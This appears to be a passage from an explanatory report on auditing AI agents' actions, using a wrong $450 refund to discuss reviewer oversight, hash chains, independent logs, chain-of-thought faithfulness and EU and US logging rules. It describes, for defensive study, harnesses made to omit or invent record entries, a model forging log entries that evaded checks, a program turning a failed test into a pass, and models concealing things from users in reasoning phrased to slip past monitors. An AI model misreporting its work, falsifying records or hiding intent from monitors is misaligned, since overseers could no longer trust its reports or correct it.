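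Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Since users chose their own mode and flagged sessions are not a random sample, some of this gap may reflect different users or different work.

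It's hard to say whether such a classifier would have stopped the $450 refund. In the earlier design, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not their results, partly so that hostile text in a result couldn't influence it. It therefore could not have detected that order 5512 belonged to another customer, but it might have blocked the refund because the customer never named an order. Anthropic's list of actions the classifier should block includes a case where a user asks an agent to "cancel my job" and the agent finds the closest match by name and tries to delete it.

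### Approval and interruption with experience

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual steps and interrupt more often. Anthropic found in February 2026 that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (single stretches of work by Claude) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

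Anthropic infers that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. This is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect measure of oversight. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only 32% of interruptions, while 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also have more time to interrupt an agent that runs longer without stopping for approval.

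A log of approvals misses much of what people do to keep an agent under control. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it live and checking the result afterwards. If the shop's support manager reads a sample of refunds every Friday, the shop should record those reviews too.

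### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that it can make people overlook problems the system failed to flag, or follow wrong advice. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) links it to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that automation leaves people with monitoring, the job they do worst.

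The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, and when they had a more favorable attitude towards AI. If the shop's reviewers can approve a refund with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, the approval rate will partly reflect the extra effort of rejecting.

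*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured automation bias as how often people switched from their own answer to incorrect advice from an AI system. Participants made an identification before they received the advice. They switched to incorrect advice in 9.0% of cases in a sample of the general public and 3.9% in a sample from the US military academy at West Point. These rates are weak evidence about people like E-07, who saw the agent's proposal before forming any view of their own.

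In Yan's experiment, people did see the proposal first. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these seven. The share was 46% when a model handled some of the routine actions, and 67% when participants had written their own rules and saw only the actions those rules sent back to them. Not every approval was a mistake, since some participants presumably wanted the lounge pass. But participants felt about equally in control under all three arrangements, so the shop shouldn't rely on its reviewers' sense of control.

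One remedy is to make people think before they can accept an answer, for instance by asking for their own answer first. Jarmak describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 participants, in which such measures reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a shop that chose its review screen by staff satisfaction might choose a less effective one.

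### Measures of reviewer quality

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend setting a maximum workload for reviewers and tracking how they cope with it. The table lists five of their measures, plus agreement between reviewers. A result on any of these measures can have more than one explanation.

| Measure | Definition | What else can affect it |
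|---|---|---|
| Queue age | How long requests have been waiting | A sudden rise in requests |
| Approvals per hour | Number of approvals by one reviewer in an hour | Easy cases |
| Dwell time | Time between opening a request and answering it | Experience, or a screen left open over lunch |
| Override rate | Share of proposals that the reviewer changes or rejects | How often the agent is wrong |
| Seeded-error detection | Share of deliberately planted errors that the reviewer catches | How obvious the errors are, and what the screen shows |
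| Agreement | How often two reviewers independently give the same verdict | Both approving almost everything |

Agreement needs a correction for chance. Cohen's kappa is (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement). In an example from Jarmak, two graders both pass 85 of 100 cases, both fail 5 and disagree on 10, five in each direction. They agree on 90% of cases, but because each passes 90%, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% by chance. Kappa is therefore 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. If both graders pass everything, observed and expected agreement are both 100%, so kappa is undefined. Kappa also doesn't measure correctness, since two careful reviewers with the shop's screen could both have approved the $450 refund.

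None of these measures covers cases that no person reviewed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of its internal agents' work each week, and that people review about 50 of them. Even perfect scores on those 50 would not show how well the automated filters handled the rest.

### Override rates and seeded errors

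A low override rate could mean that the agent is nearly always right or that the reviewer isn't looking. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to build, defend and test software, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing". That is too strong when the reviewer has seen few cases. If the agent gets 1% of refunds wrong and a reviewer sees 50, there is a 61% chance that none of them is wrong (0.99 to the power of 50). After 500 refunds, the chance is below 1%, so a record without overrides is suspicious.

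This comparison requires the agent's error rate, which the shop may not know. Seeded errors, which are known mistakes that the operator plants among the real cases, offer a way around this. Suppose that two reviewers, Lee and Cole, each override 10 of 1,000 refunds. The shop adds 40 planted errors to each queue. Lee catches 36 of them and Cole catches 4. If the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, and all the overrides were correct, the number of real errors is roughly the number of overrides divided by the catch rate:

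- Lee: 10 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 11 errors, so the agent was right about 99% of the time and one error got through.
- Cole: 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 errors, so the agent was right about 90% of the time and 90 errors got through.

Lee and Cole have the same override rate, but Lee's agent is good, while Cole's is bad and Cole misses most of its mistakes. The estimate for Cole is rough because catching 4 of 40 planted errors is consistent with a true catch rate of about 4% to 23%, or about 40 to 250 real errors. The shop would need to plant more errors to narrow that range much.

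A poor catch rate still doesn't prove that the reviewer is careless. If the shop planted refunds on the wrong order, everyone using its current screen would miss them. Reid and colleagues suggest establishing the right answers to past cases, with enough time and resources, and comparing them with what reviewers catch under their normal workload. The shop could also have the same reviewers repeat some cases with the full order in front of them. If their catch rate rises sharply, the problem is the screen or the workload.

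The test should also include refunds known to be correct, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures. Planted refunds also need a mark that reviewers can't see in the record. Without the mark, the harness might pay them, or the shop might later count them as the agent's own mistakes.

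### The objection from surveillance

To calculate these measures, an employer has to record what each reviewer looked at and for how long. Staff may reasonably see this as surveillance. It can also distort the data. A reviewer who knows that short dwell times look bad can leave each request open for a minute, and one who worries that their override rate looks too low can reject a few valid refunds.

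One reply is that the employer doesn't have to use the measures to judge individuals. Jarmak writes that "Speed is not negligence", and would use a short approval time only to decide where to test a change to the review process. When the workload exceeds the limit, Reid and colleagues would slow the agents down, pause less important ones or add reviewers. The shop could do all of this with figures for a whole shift rather than for each reviewer. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* adds that reviewers need real authority to decide and enough time to use it. The shop therefore shouldn't penalize reviewers who miss an hourly target because they stopped to check an order.

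Detailed records can also protect staff, as they would protect E-07, but this doesn't fully answer the objection. Figures for a whole shift can hide one person who approves everything, and investigating a particular refund still requires knowing who approved it. A reasonable compromise is to keep names in the decision records, open those records only for a specific investigation, and use group figures for day-to-day management. A log of who opened the named records would let reviewers check that the shop keeps to this arrangement.

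## Can an outsider check that the record is true and complete?

The shop wrote most of the refund record itself, so a customer or auditor may suspect that it changed, omitted or invented entries. A record has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since the harness wrote them, and completeness if it includes every event that belongs in it. Neither property makes the entries true, because the harness may have written something false. The hash chain, the most common technical protection, protects only integrity.

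### How a hash chain works

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry depends on the entry itself and on the hash before it. The system that Shaw tested uses this formula:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry in a standard text format, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry, and ‖ means the two are joined before hashing. SHA-256 is a public hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain begins with a fixed value, h₀.

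Three entries from the refund could look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lookup returned order 5512, owner C-362 | 0000 | 3fa9 |
| 2 | Reviewer E-07 approved $450 on order 5512 | 3fa9 | b21c |
| 3 | Refund call sent for $450 on order 5512 | b21c | 77e0 |

Suppose someone at the shop later changes the owner in entry 1 to C-118 to make the refund look correct. The entry's new hash might be c804. Entry 2 still contains 3fa9, so anyone who recalculates the chain will notice the change. But the shop could recalculate all three hashes, and the chain would be consistent again. A digital signature would stop an intruder from doing this, but not the shop, which holds the signing key.

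*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes a remedy in which someone outside the operator's control regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash. The table shows what this adds if the outsider stored "3 entries, 77e0" after the refund.

| What happened | Chain alone | Chain and outside copy |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edited entry 1 and nothing else | Detected | Detected |
| The shop edited entry 1 and recalculated every hash | Missed | Detected |
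| Entry 3 disappeared | Missed | Detected |
| The harness never recorded the approval | Missed | Missed |
| The harness recorded the wrong owner from the start | Missed | Missed |

The outside copy also protects only entries that existed when the outsider stored it. In the chains Shaw exported, up to several hundred recent entries had no signed checkpoint yet.

### Records lost in a crash

A chain can lose its last entries without anyone being dishonest. To save time, a database can report an entry as saved shortly before it is safely on disk. If the database crashes in between, the entry is lost. In Shaw's example of another $450 refund, the policy decision point allows the refund, the agent pays it, and a crash then erases the record of the permission. The shorter chain still passes its check, so an auditor finds no record that the payment was allowed and no sign that an entry is missing.

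The system Shaw tested avoids this by saving each decision to disk before it answers. If it can't save the decision, it returns an error. Shaw ran five tests for each of 13 kinds of fault, such as killing the database, cutting its network connection and filling its storage. Five more runs had no fault, for a total of 70. The clients kept their own list of what the system had told them, and a separate program compared this list with the chain.

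The clients sent 155,946 requests and received 125,112 decisions. Every decision they received was in the chain exactly once, and every decision in the chain belonged to a real request. Shaw then repeated the database crash five times with asynchronous commit, a setting that lets the database report success early. Seven decisions that clients had already received disappeared, at least one in each run, but all five chains still passed their checks. This control shows that the comparison can detect a loss.

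Five runs of each kind are too few to show how rare losses are, because decisions are at risk mainly in the few hundred milliseconds around a fault. All the runs were on one laptop, and Shaw built both the system and the program that checked it. Shaw did not test power cuts or a dishonest operator, and assumed that every tool call went through the policy decision point.

The guarantee also depends on what the client does when it gets no answer. It can refuse to run the tool, or run it and save a marker showing that no decision was available. In 17,810 calls with three kinds of fault, clients set to refuse never ran a call without a recorded permission. By default, though, the system runs the call and saves the marker, so an organization has to change this setting to get the full protection.

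Saving every decision first slows the system. At low load, it took 12.9 of the 28.6 milliseconds the server spent on each decision, or about 45%. Entries in the same chain also have to wait for each other. One chain could handle a median of 58.5 decisions per second while answering 99% of requests within half a second, though this rate varied from 19.4 to 63.9 between repetitions. That is plenty for a shop's refunds, but it may be too slow for a company that puts every tool call by thousands of agents into one chain. Four separate chains together handled about three times as many decisions as one. A distant database slows the system much more. When Shaw added 100 milliseconds to each exchange with the database, the system delivered about one decision per second.

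### Why "recorded" does not mean "executed"

In Shaw's tests, some decisions reached the client late or not at all, so an "allow" entry doesn't prove that the agent acted. No system can remove this uncertainty completely, because the connection can always fail after the system saves a decision and before the client receives it.

The opposite confusion can arise when a call has both a marker and a decision. In 65 calls, the client gave up waiting, ran the tool and saved its marker, but the system still recorded a decision. Both entries are accurate, but an auditor who adds up the calls with and without a decision would count these 65 twice. Shaw suggests two untested changes. The client could send its deadline with the request so that the system can refuse late requests, and it could link each marker to the decision it stopped waiting for.

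For the $450 refund, the payment gateway's own list settles the matter.

### What a harness leaves out

The faults Shaw described were accidents in a system designed to keep a complete record. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask in *Hearsay* whether an outsider can check a record that the harness may have written incorrectly. They take the title from the courtroom rule that a party's statements about its own conduct don't prove that conduct.

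They first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, mostly for programming. None of them keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the harness. Three keep a log that the harness can only add to, and the other thirteen don't. A language model made these judgements and had to cite a file and line for each one. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen, but no person rechecked this property. The sample excludes products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

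To test whether a hash chain would help, researchers made a harness called aider write a false record while it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, leaves events out of its records even when nobody has tampered with them. It accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends three together, the harness rejects them, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the three calls nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Among 365 records they had not altered, Dai and colleagues found only 33 that were misleading, nearly all from SWE-agent. But a reader can't tell from a record alone whether it is misleading.

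### What careful readers notice

In the main experiment, five harnesses ran models from three companies on fourteen programming tasks. Three language models and several groups of people then read the records. They also received the output of the failing test from before the run and the final code change, which did not come from the harness.

The records helped both models and people find what had gone wrong. With the records, the three models named the fault in 91%, 81% and 74% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code. People who read one record per task named it, by majority vote, in 11 of the 14 tasks.

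The readers were much worse at noticing false records. Dai and colleagues copied 115 records and removed, changed or invented one item in each copy. The changes were subtle enough that a strong model shown both versions side by side couldn't pick out the altered one more often than chance, and the readers saw one version at a time.

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
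|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini catches 85% of altered records, but the second column shows that it also flags many clean ones. If 10 of an auditor's 1,000 records were altered, Gemini would flag 8 or 9 of them at these rates, along with about 416 clean records. Claude would flag 5 altered records and about 50 clean ones, which leaves the auditor fewer false alarms to review but misses half of the alterations.

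Missing entries were especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude said no for 5 of 13 honest records and 7 of 14 with a missing reply, while DeepSeek said no for 11 of 14 and 8 of 14. These results don't suggest that either model could tell the difference. Both did better with invented sentences, which Claude flagged in all 14 cases and DeepSeek in 11. But when Dai and colleagues only asked what had happened in the run, Claude repeated the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time, and an unsuspecting auditor could easily do the same.

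The models also overestimated the strength of their evidence. They had to quote the passages behind their answers and mark which ones rested on more than the agent's own words. The shares they marked were 18 to 55 percentage points higher than those a mechanical check found, so it's risky to ask a model both to summarize a record and to judge how reliable its summary is.

### What a second writer adds

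A second writer is a component outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same actions. Every harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so Dai and colleagues placed a log at each of these two points. One log records every message between the harness and the model, and the other records every program started and every file changed. A simple program then compares these logs with the harness's record to find omissions, which appear only in the outside logs, and inventions or alterations, which appear only in the harness's record.

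The best test of this method used 84 runs with a model from a third company, and Dai and colleagues set all the rules before the runs began. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. It also found material missing from 15 of the clean records, but SWE-agent had actually left that material out.

An earlier test is harder to interpret because Dai and colleagues changed the rules after seeing the results. The comparison detected 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exceptions they had defined in advance, it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. After reading these records, they added more exceptions, which reduced the number of flagged clean records to one. The test with 84 runs used fixed rules but covered only three harnesses. When they later applied the same rules to the other two harnesses, the comparison detected 52 of 56 alterations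 and flagged no clean records.

They also gave a model the full rules and asked it to add one undetectable false entry to each of 50 records, in two rounds. Newly written text never got through in 65 attempts. Copies of a genuine sentence from the same record got through all 35 times, because the comparison only checked whether the sentence had occurred. After a one-line change that lets each logged item count only once, all 50 attempts in the second round failed. A shop would need a similar rule for approvals, or its harness could use one genuine approval to justify two refunds.

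Keeping a log on each side of the harness helps. In another experiment, a small program changed a failed software test into a pass before the result reached the model or the record, so the log of messages to the model also contained the false result. But the log on the other side contained the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded. This exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

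In the refund case, the payment gateway keeps a separate record that can confirm someone paid $450 on order 5512, but it has no record of the lookup. The model's provider might have one, because the harness sent the lookup's result to the model. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from their 84 runs, and every copy matched their own log exactly. If the shop's provider still had such a copy, it could confirm that the model had received "owner C-362", even if the shop had since edited its own records. A log on the shop's server would be weaker evidence, because it is independent of the harness but not of the shop.

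### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao sets out what an auditor can conclude from records like these. A claim that every action met a policy can receive one of three verdicts:

- It is *supported* if the evidence shows that the records captured every action the claim covers and that each one complied.
- It is *contradicted* if the records establish that at least one of these actions broke the policy.
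- It is *undecidable* in all other cases, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

In Zhao's example of the email agent, a firm says that a person approves every external email. Zhao turns this into a claim that an auditor can check: every email with an attachment sent outside the firm in March met version 3 of policy P-7. This policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the exact attachment before the email goes out. The agent keeps its own log, an authorization server records approvals, and a mail gateway records deliveries.

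| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings | Claim undecidable | The settings show what the agent could send, not what it sent |
| One email on which all three logs agree | This email complied | The claim remains open until the auditor has checked every other email |
| An email confirmed in the agent's chat window, with no approval in the server's complete log | Claim contradicted | P-7 requires an approval recorded by the server |
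| An email with no link to an approval, from an hour for which the server's log is lost | Undecidable for this email | There may have been an approval in the lost log |
| An email in the gateway's log but not in the agent's signed log, which passes its check | Undecidable for this email | Someone else may have sent it from the same account |

The email confirmed in the chat window is enough to contradict the claim for all of March, because the agent's own interface recorded that confirmation and nothing outside the agent shows that anyone approved this recipient and attachment. The user may well have intended to send the email, but Zhao's verdict concerns only the policy, not what the user meant or who is legally responsible.

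### Why a party's own log can't support its claim

Zhao proves that some claims can never be supported by the audited party's records alone. The proof compares two possible histories. In one, the agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the other, it also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log is the same in both histories, so an auditor who reads nothing else must give the same verdict in both. The only safe verdict is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if the third email exists and "contradicted" would be wrong if it doesn't.

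Suppose an agent's log lists two emails. An outsider can't use signatures and hash chains to tell whether the agent also sent a third, unlogged email, because the log passes its check either way. The mail gateway's log would help, because it contains the third email only if the agent sent it. Similarly, if only the agent's software records approvals, the same records could exist even if nobody approved anything.

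The proof depends on four assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave out actions but never records one that didn't happen.
- The independent writer accurately records everything that passes through it, and the audited party can't alter or forge its records.
- An approval recorded for a signed-in account came from the account's owner.
- A record described as complete contains every event of its kind for the period.

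The first assumption is generous, since the experiments with aider show that a harness can be made to invent entries. Without it, even more histories would fit the same records, which would strengthen the case against relying on the party's own log. But some contradictions would become less certain, because an apparent violation could be an invented entry. The third assumption fails wherever colleagues share a password.

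An outsider may find the second assumption the hardest to accept. In Zhao's example, the approval server and mail gateway belong to other teams in the same firm. That is a reasonable safeguard against a careless or dishonest agent team, but a customer in a dispute with the firm may not regard its IT department as independent. Zhao's result also shows only that an independent record is necessary. It isn't enough if the agent can send emails that bypass the gateway. Zhao hasn't tested whether auditors who use this method reach better verdicts.

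This makes it harder for the shop to support its claim that a person approved every refund above $200 in March. The gateway's list can show all of those refunds, provided that the agent has no other way to pay. But if the harness writes the approval log, an auditor can't confirm that a person approved each one. The claim would be undecidable even though E-07 did approve the $450 refund. The shop could fix this by having reviewers sign in to a separate approval service that keeps its own log.

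### What the agent's written reasoning is worth

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. The shop may not be able to read this reasoning to find out why the agent chose order 5512. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation of this feature, the company's models return the full reasoning only in encrypted form, which the operator can store but not read. A different model writes a summary of the reasoning, and the newest models leave the summary out unless the operator asks for it.

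OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and provides summaries on request, and Google offers summaries that developers can switch on. But a survey in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found that DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral were returning the raw reasoning as of March 2026. A decision record should therefore state whether its "reasoning" entry is the original or a summary, and the shop needs to switch summaries on before something goes wrong.

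Even the original reasoning may leave out what drove the decision. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering, mentioned relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which such models acknowledged the hint's influence substantially more often than other models did, though the experiment used only one type of hint and one set of exam questions.

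Written reasoning seems more likely to be faithful when the task is hard. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that the reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. In other cases, a model may keep writing out its reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. Choosing the latest order from a lookup is easy, so the shop probably shouldn't rely much on the reasoning recorded for its refund.

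There is also evidence that reasoning can strongly affect what an agent does. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave two small models a choice between moving a locked file and an unlocked one, and swapped the reasoning between two versions of the case. The models mostly acted on the reasoning they received. In a harder version, the lock changed once before the decision. Without any reasoning, one model tended to act on the outdated state, moving the locked file in 17 cases and the unlocked one in 4.

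Agents also usually do what they say they have decided to do. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), one model's action differed from its explicitly marked decision in 1.4% of cases where it gave one. When the researchers used a program to extract decisions from ordinary text instead, the mismatch rate appeared about ten times too high, because the text often mentioned several options and the program picked the wrong one. An operator that wants to compare decisions with actions should therefore have the agent state its decision in a separate field. The comparison can confirm what the agent decided, but it gives little evidence of why.

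These results are compatible. A model can follow its written reasoning closely and still omit from it a hint that shaped both the reasoning and the answer. The explanation it gives to a user can leave out even more. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a model that planned, in its reasoning, how to hide something from the user. In another case, the model described the concealment in its reasoning as offering "a different perspective", which a monitor might not recognize as deceptive. These individual examples show that such things can happen, but not how often.

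A model's stated reasoning may reflect its internal process but be of little use to a monitor, or it may be useful without reflecting that process. Li, Ma and colleagues studied three models whose internals researchers can inspect (*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, 2026). In a task about security flaws, they found internal signs of information that influenced the answer, but a monitor that had the correct answer did no better than always guessing the most common result. In a second task, which used hints from an authority, a monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

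The shop should therefore treat the agent's reasoning as a lead. A summary such as "found the customer's latest order under Martin" would be a good reason to check how the lookup works. An outside log could prove that the model wrote the summary, but not that the order belonged to the right Martin.

The shop often doesn't need the agent's reasoning. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) uses only tool calls, their arguments and their results to judge whether the information an agent had obtained supported the exact action it took. In the refund case, the mismatch between the customer and the order's owner is enough to show that the agent had no basis for the refund, whatever reasons it gave.

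## What do laws and standards require, and what do they leave out?

The shop probably has no AI-specific duty to log its refunds. The EU's AI Act contains detailed logging rules, but they cover only systems it classifies as high-risk and don't apply yet. They also require much less than the refund record contains, so a company could comply and still be unable to explain a payment on the wrong order.

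### When an agent counts as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its purpose. The product rule covers AI that acts as a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a toy, if the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body. Annex I of the Act lists the EU laws on such products. Annex III lists the high-risk purposes. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing as examples of these purposes.

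Annex III does not list paying refunds, so the refund agent is not high-risk, although its decisions are consequential. If the shop also let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, that would probably count as credit scoring, and the logging rules would apply.

Some systems with a purpose listed in Annex III are exempt because they pose no significant risk of harm. The amended text of the Act, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work as examples. Systems that profile people do not qualify. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before the system goes on the market.

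According to William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, the European Commission would treat several agents as one system if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A company therefore couldn't avoid the rules by dividing the work among agents. For example, if one agent summarizes job applications, a second ranks them and a third sends the rejections, the company could not claim that the first does only preparatory work.

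Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, because human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status. A company might still argue that its agent doesn't materially influence decisions because people make them. Its own review records could undermine that argument if they show reviewers approving nearly everything within seconds.

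These interpretations come from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft in May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026).

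### The logging duties in the AI Act

The Act divides duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer uses it. A company that builds a hiring agent for its own use is both provider and deployer.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
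| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system |
| 18 | Provider | Technical documentation, kept for ten years |
| 19 | Provider | Logs under its control, kept for at least six months |
| 26(2) | Deployer | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Logs under its control, kept for at least six months |

Article 12 defines a log's contents mainly by purpose. The log must cover events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those fields are the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

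The EU AI Act doesn't list the fields that a hiring agent must log. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act prescribes none for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or tasks handed to other agents. A regulator could still reject an entry such as "candidate lookup: success", because Article 12 requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. But a company can't tell from the Act's text alone how much detail is enough.

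Six months is the minimum retention period, and the period must also suit the system's purpose. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the period may end before anyone notices a gradual attack. The shop learned of the wrong refund after a week, but a pattern in hiring decisions might take years to appear. By then, the records of individual decisions might be gone, though the provider would still have the technical documentation.

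Both retention duties cover only logs under the company's control. If a company uses an agent that runs on a vendor's servers, the vendor may hold most of the log. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret logs. Before buying the system, the company should check that these logs include the results of tool calls, because it may have no way to recover them later.

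Article 14's oversight rules require a design that helps reviewers stay aware of automation bias and lets them reject the system's output. They do not require a record of what reviewers saw or how long they took. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that an organizational chart does not prove oversight. It recommends evidence such as a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, the trigger for intervention and the escalation route. The shop could supply all of this for the $450 refund, and an auditor would still not learn that the order number was missing from the screen.

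### When the duties begin

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027 and the date for products under Annex I to 2 August 2028. The regulation's stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

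Systems in use before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore put a hiring agent into service in November 2027 and stay outside the rules until its design changed significantly. That may happen soon, since companies often change an agent's model, prompts and tools. The regulation doesn't specify whether a new model alone counts as a significant change.

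### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal law that requires logs from AI agents. Companies must instead follow record-keeping rules for particular sectors and states, many of which apply whether or not AI made the decision. For consumer credit, the federal Regulation B requires lenders to keep certain records for 25 months: applications, the information used to evaluate them and any statement of reasons for a refusal. In California, employment regulations that took effect in October 2025 require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. State rules in particular change quickly, so a company should confirm these periods before relying on them.

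Both periods are much longer than the AI Act's six months. Regulation B is also closer to what a company needs in order to learn from its decisions, because it covers the information behind a decision and the reasons for it. But a lender could comply without recording which model version produced a score or how long a loan officer looked at it. Neither rule covers the shop's refunds.

### Standards and drafts

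Standards bodies are writing more detailed documents, but a company can ignore a draft without breaking the law. Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the IETF, often use "MUST" in capitals. As Zhao explains, the word marks a requirement for conforming to the draft and creates no legal duty.

Two formal standards deal directly with logging. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Zhao described guidance on logging as still in preparation in September 2026. If the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers, though providers may comply another way.

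NIST's drafts cover related subjects. AI 300-1 covers how to document datasets and models, and leaves whole systems to future work. It would help the shop describe the agent's model, but not the lookup tool or the rule that sends large refunds to a person. AI 200-2 covers evaluation and warns that benchmarks often measure proxies.

Three Internet-Drafts are more specific to agents. One of them, the draft on agent identity management (AIMS), leaves an action's arguments out of its minimum audit fields. It also requires permission to come from an authorization server, so a click in the agent's own interface would not authorize the refund by itself. An IETF working group has adopted AIMS, but the draft is unfinished.

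Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that the user's software, the agent and each outside service write their own records, with a shared identifier to link them. There are four types:

- interaction records, such as prompts, approvals and refusals
- action records, written where the action takes effect
- delegation records, which show who gave authority to whom
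- authorization transition records, which show how permissions changed over time.

In the refund case, the payment gateway would be a second writer. The draft also keeps the record store separate from the agent. The May 2026 version was due to expire on 19 November 2026, because Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format with twelve mandatory fields and a hash chain. It is one person's proposal, and the IETF has not endorsed it. One useful rule requires high-risk systems to write a log entry before any action that moves money.

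However, Sharif's draft is an unreliable guide to the law. The August 2026 version gives that month as the start of the EU's logging duty, but the EU had postponed it in July. The draft also claims that Article 12(2) requires logs to follow recognized standards, but the article contains no such requirement. It describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on AI system lifecycles, when its subject is logging.

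### Minimum contents compared with what the shop needs

To learn from the $450 refund, the shop needs a record of the call's arguments, the policy version, some evidence of how good the review was, and the later discovery that the order was wrong. The table shows how far each text requires or provides for these items.

| Text | Arguments | Policy version | Quality of review | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
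| AI Act, most high-risk uses | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Input that produced a match | Not listed | Names of the people who verified it | Not listed |
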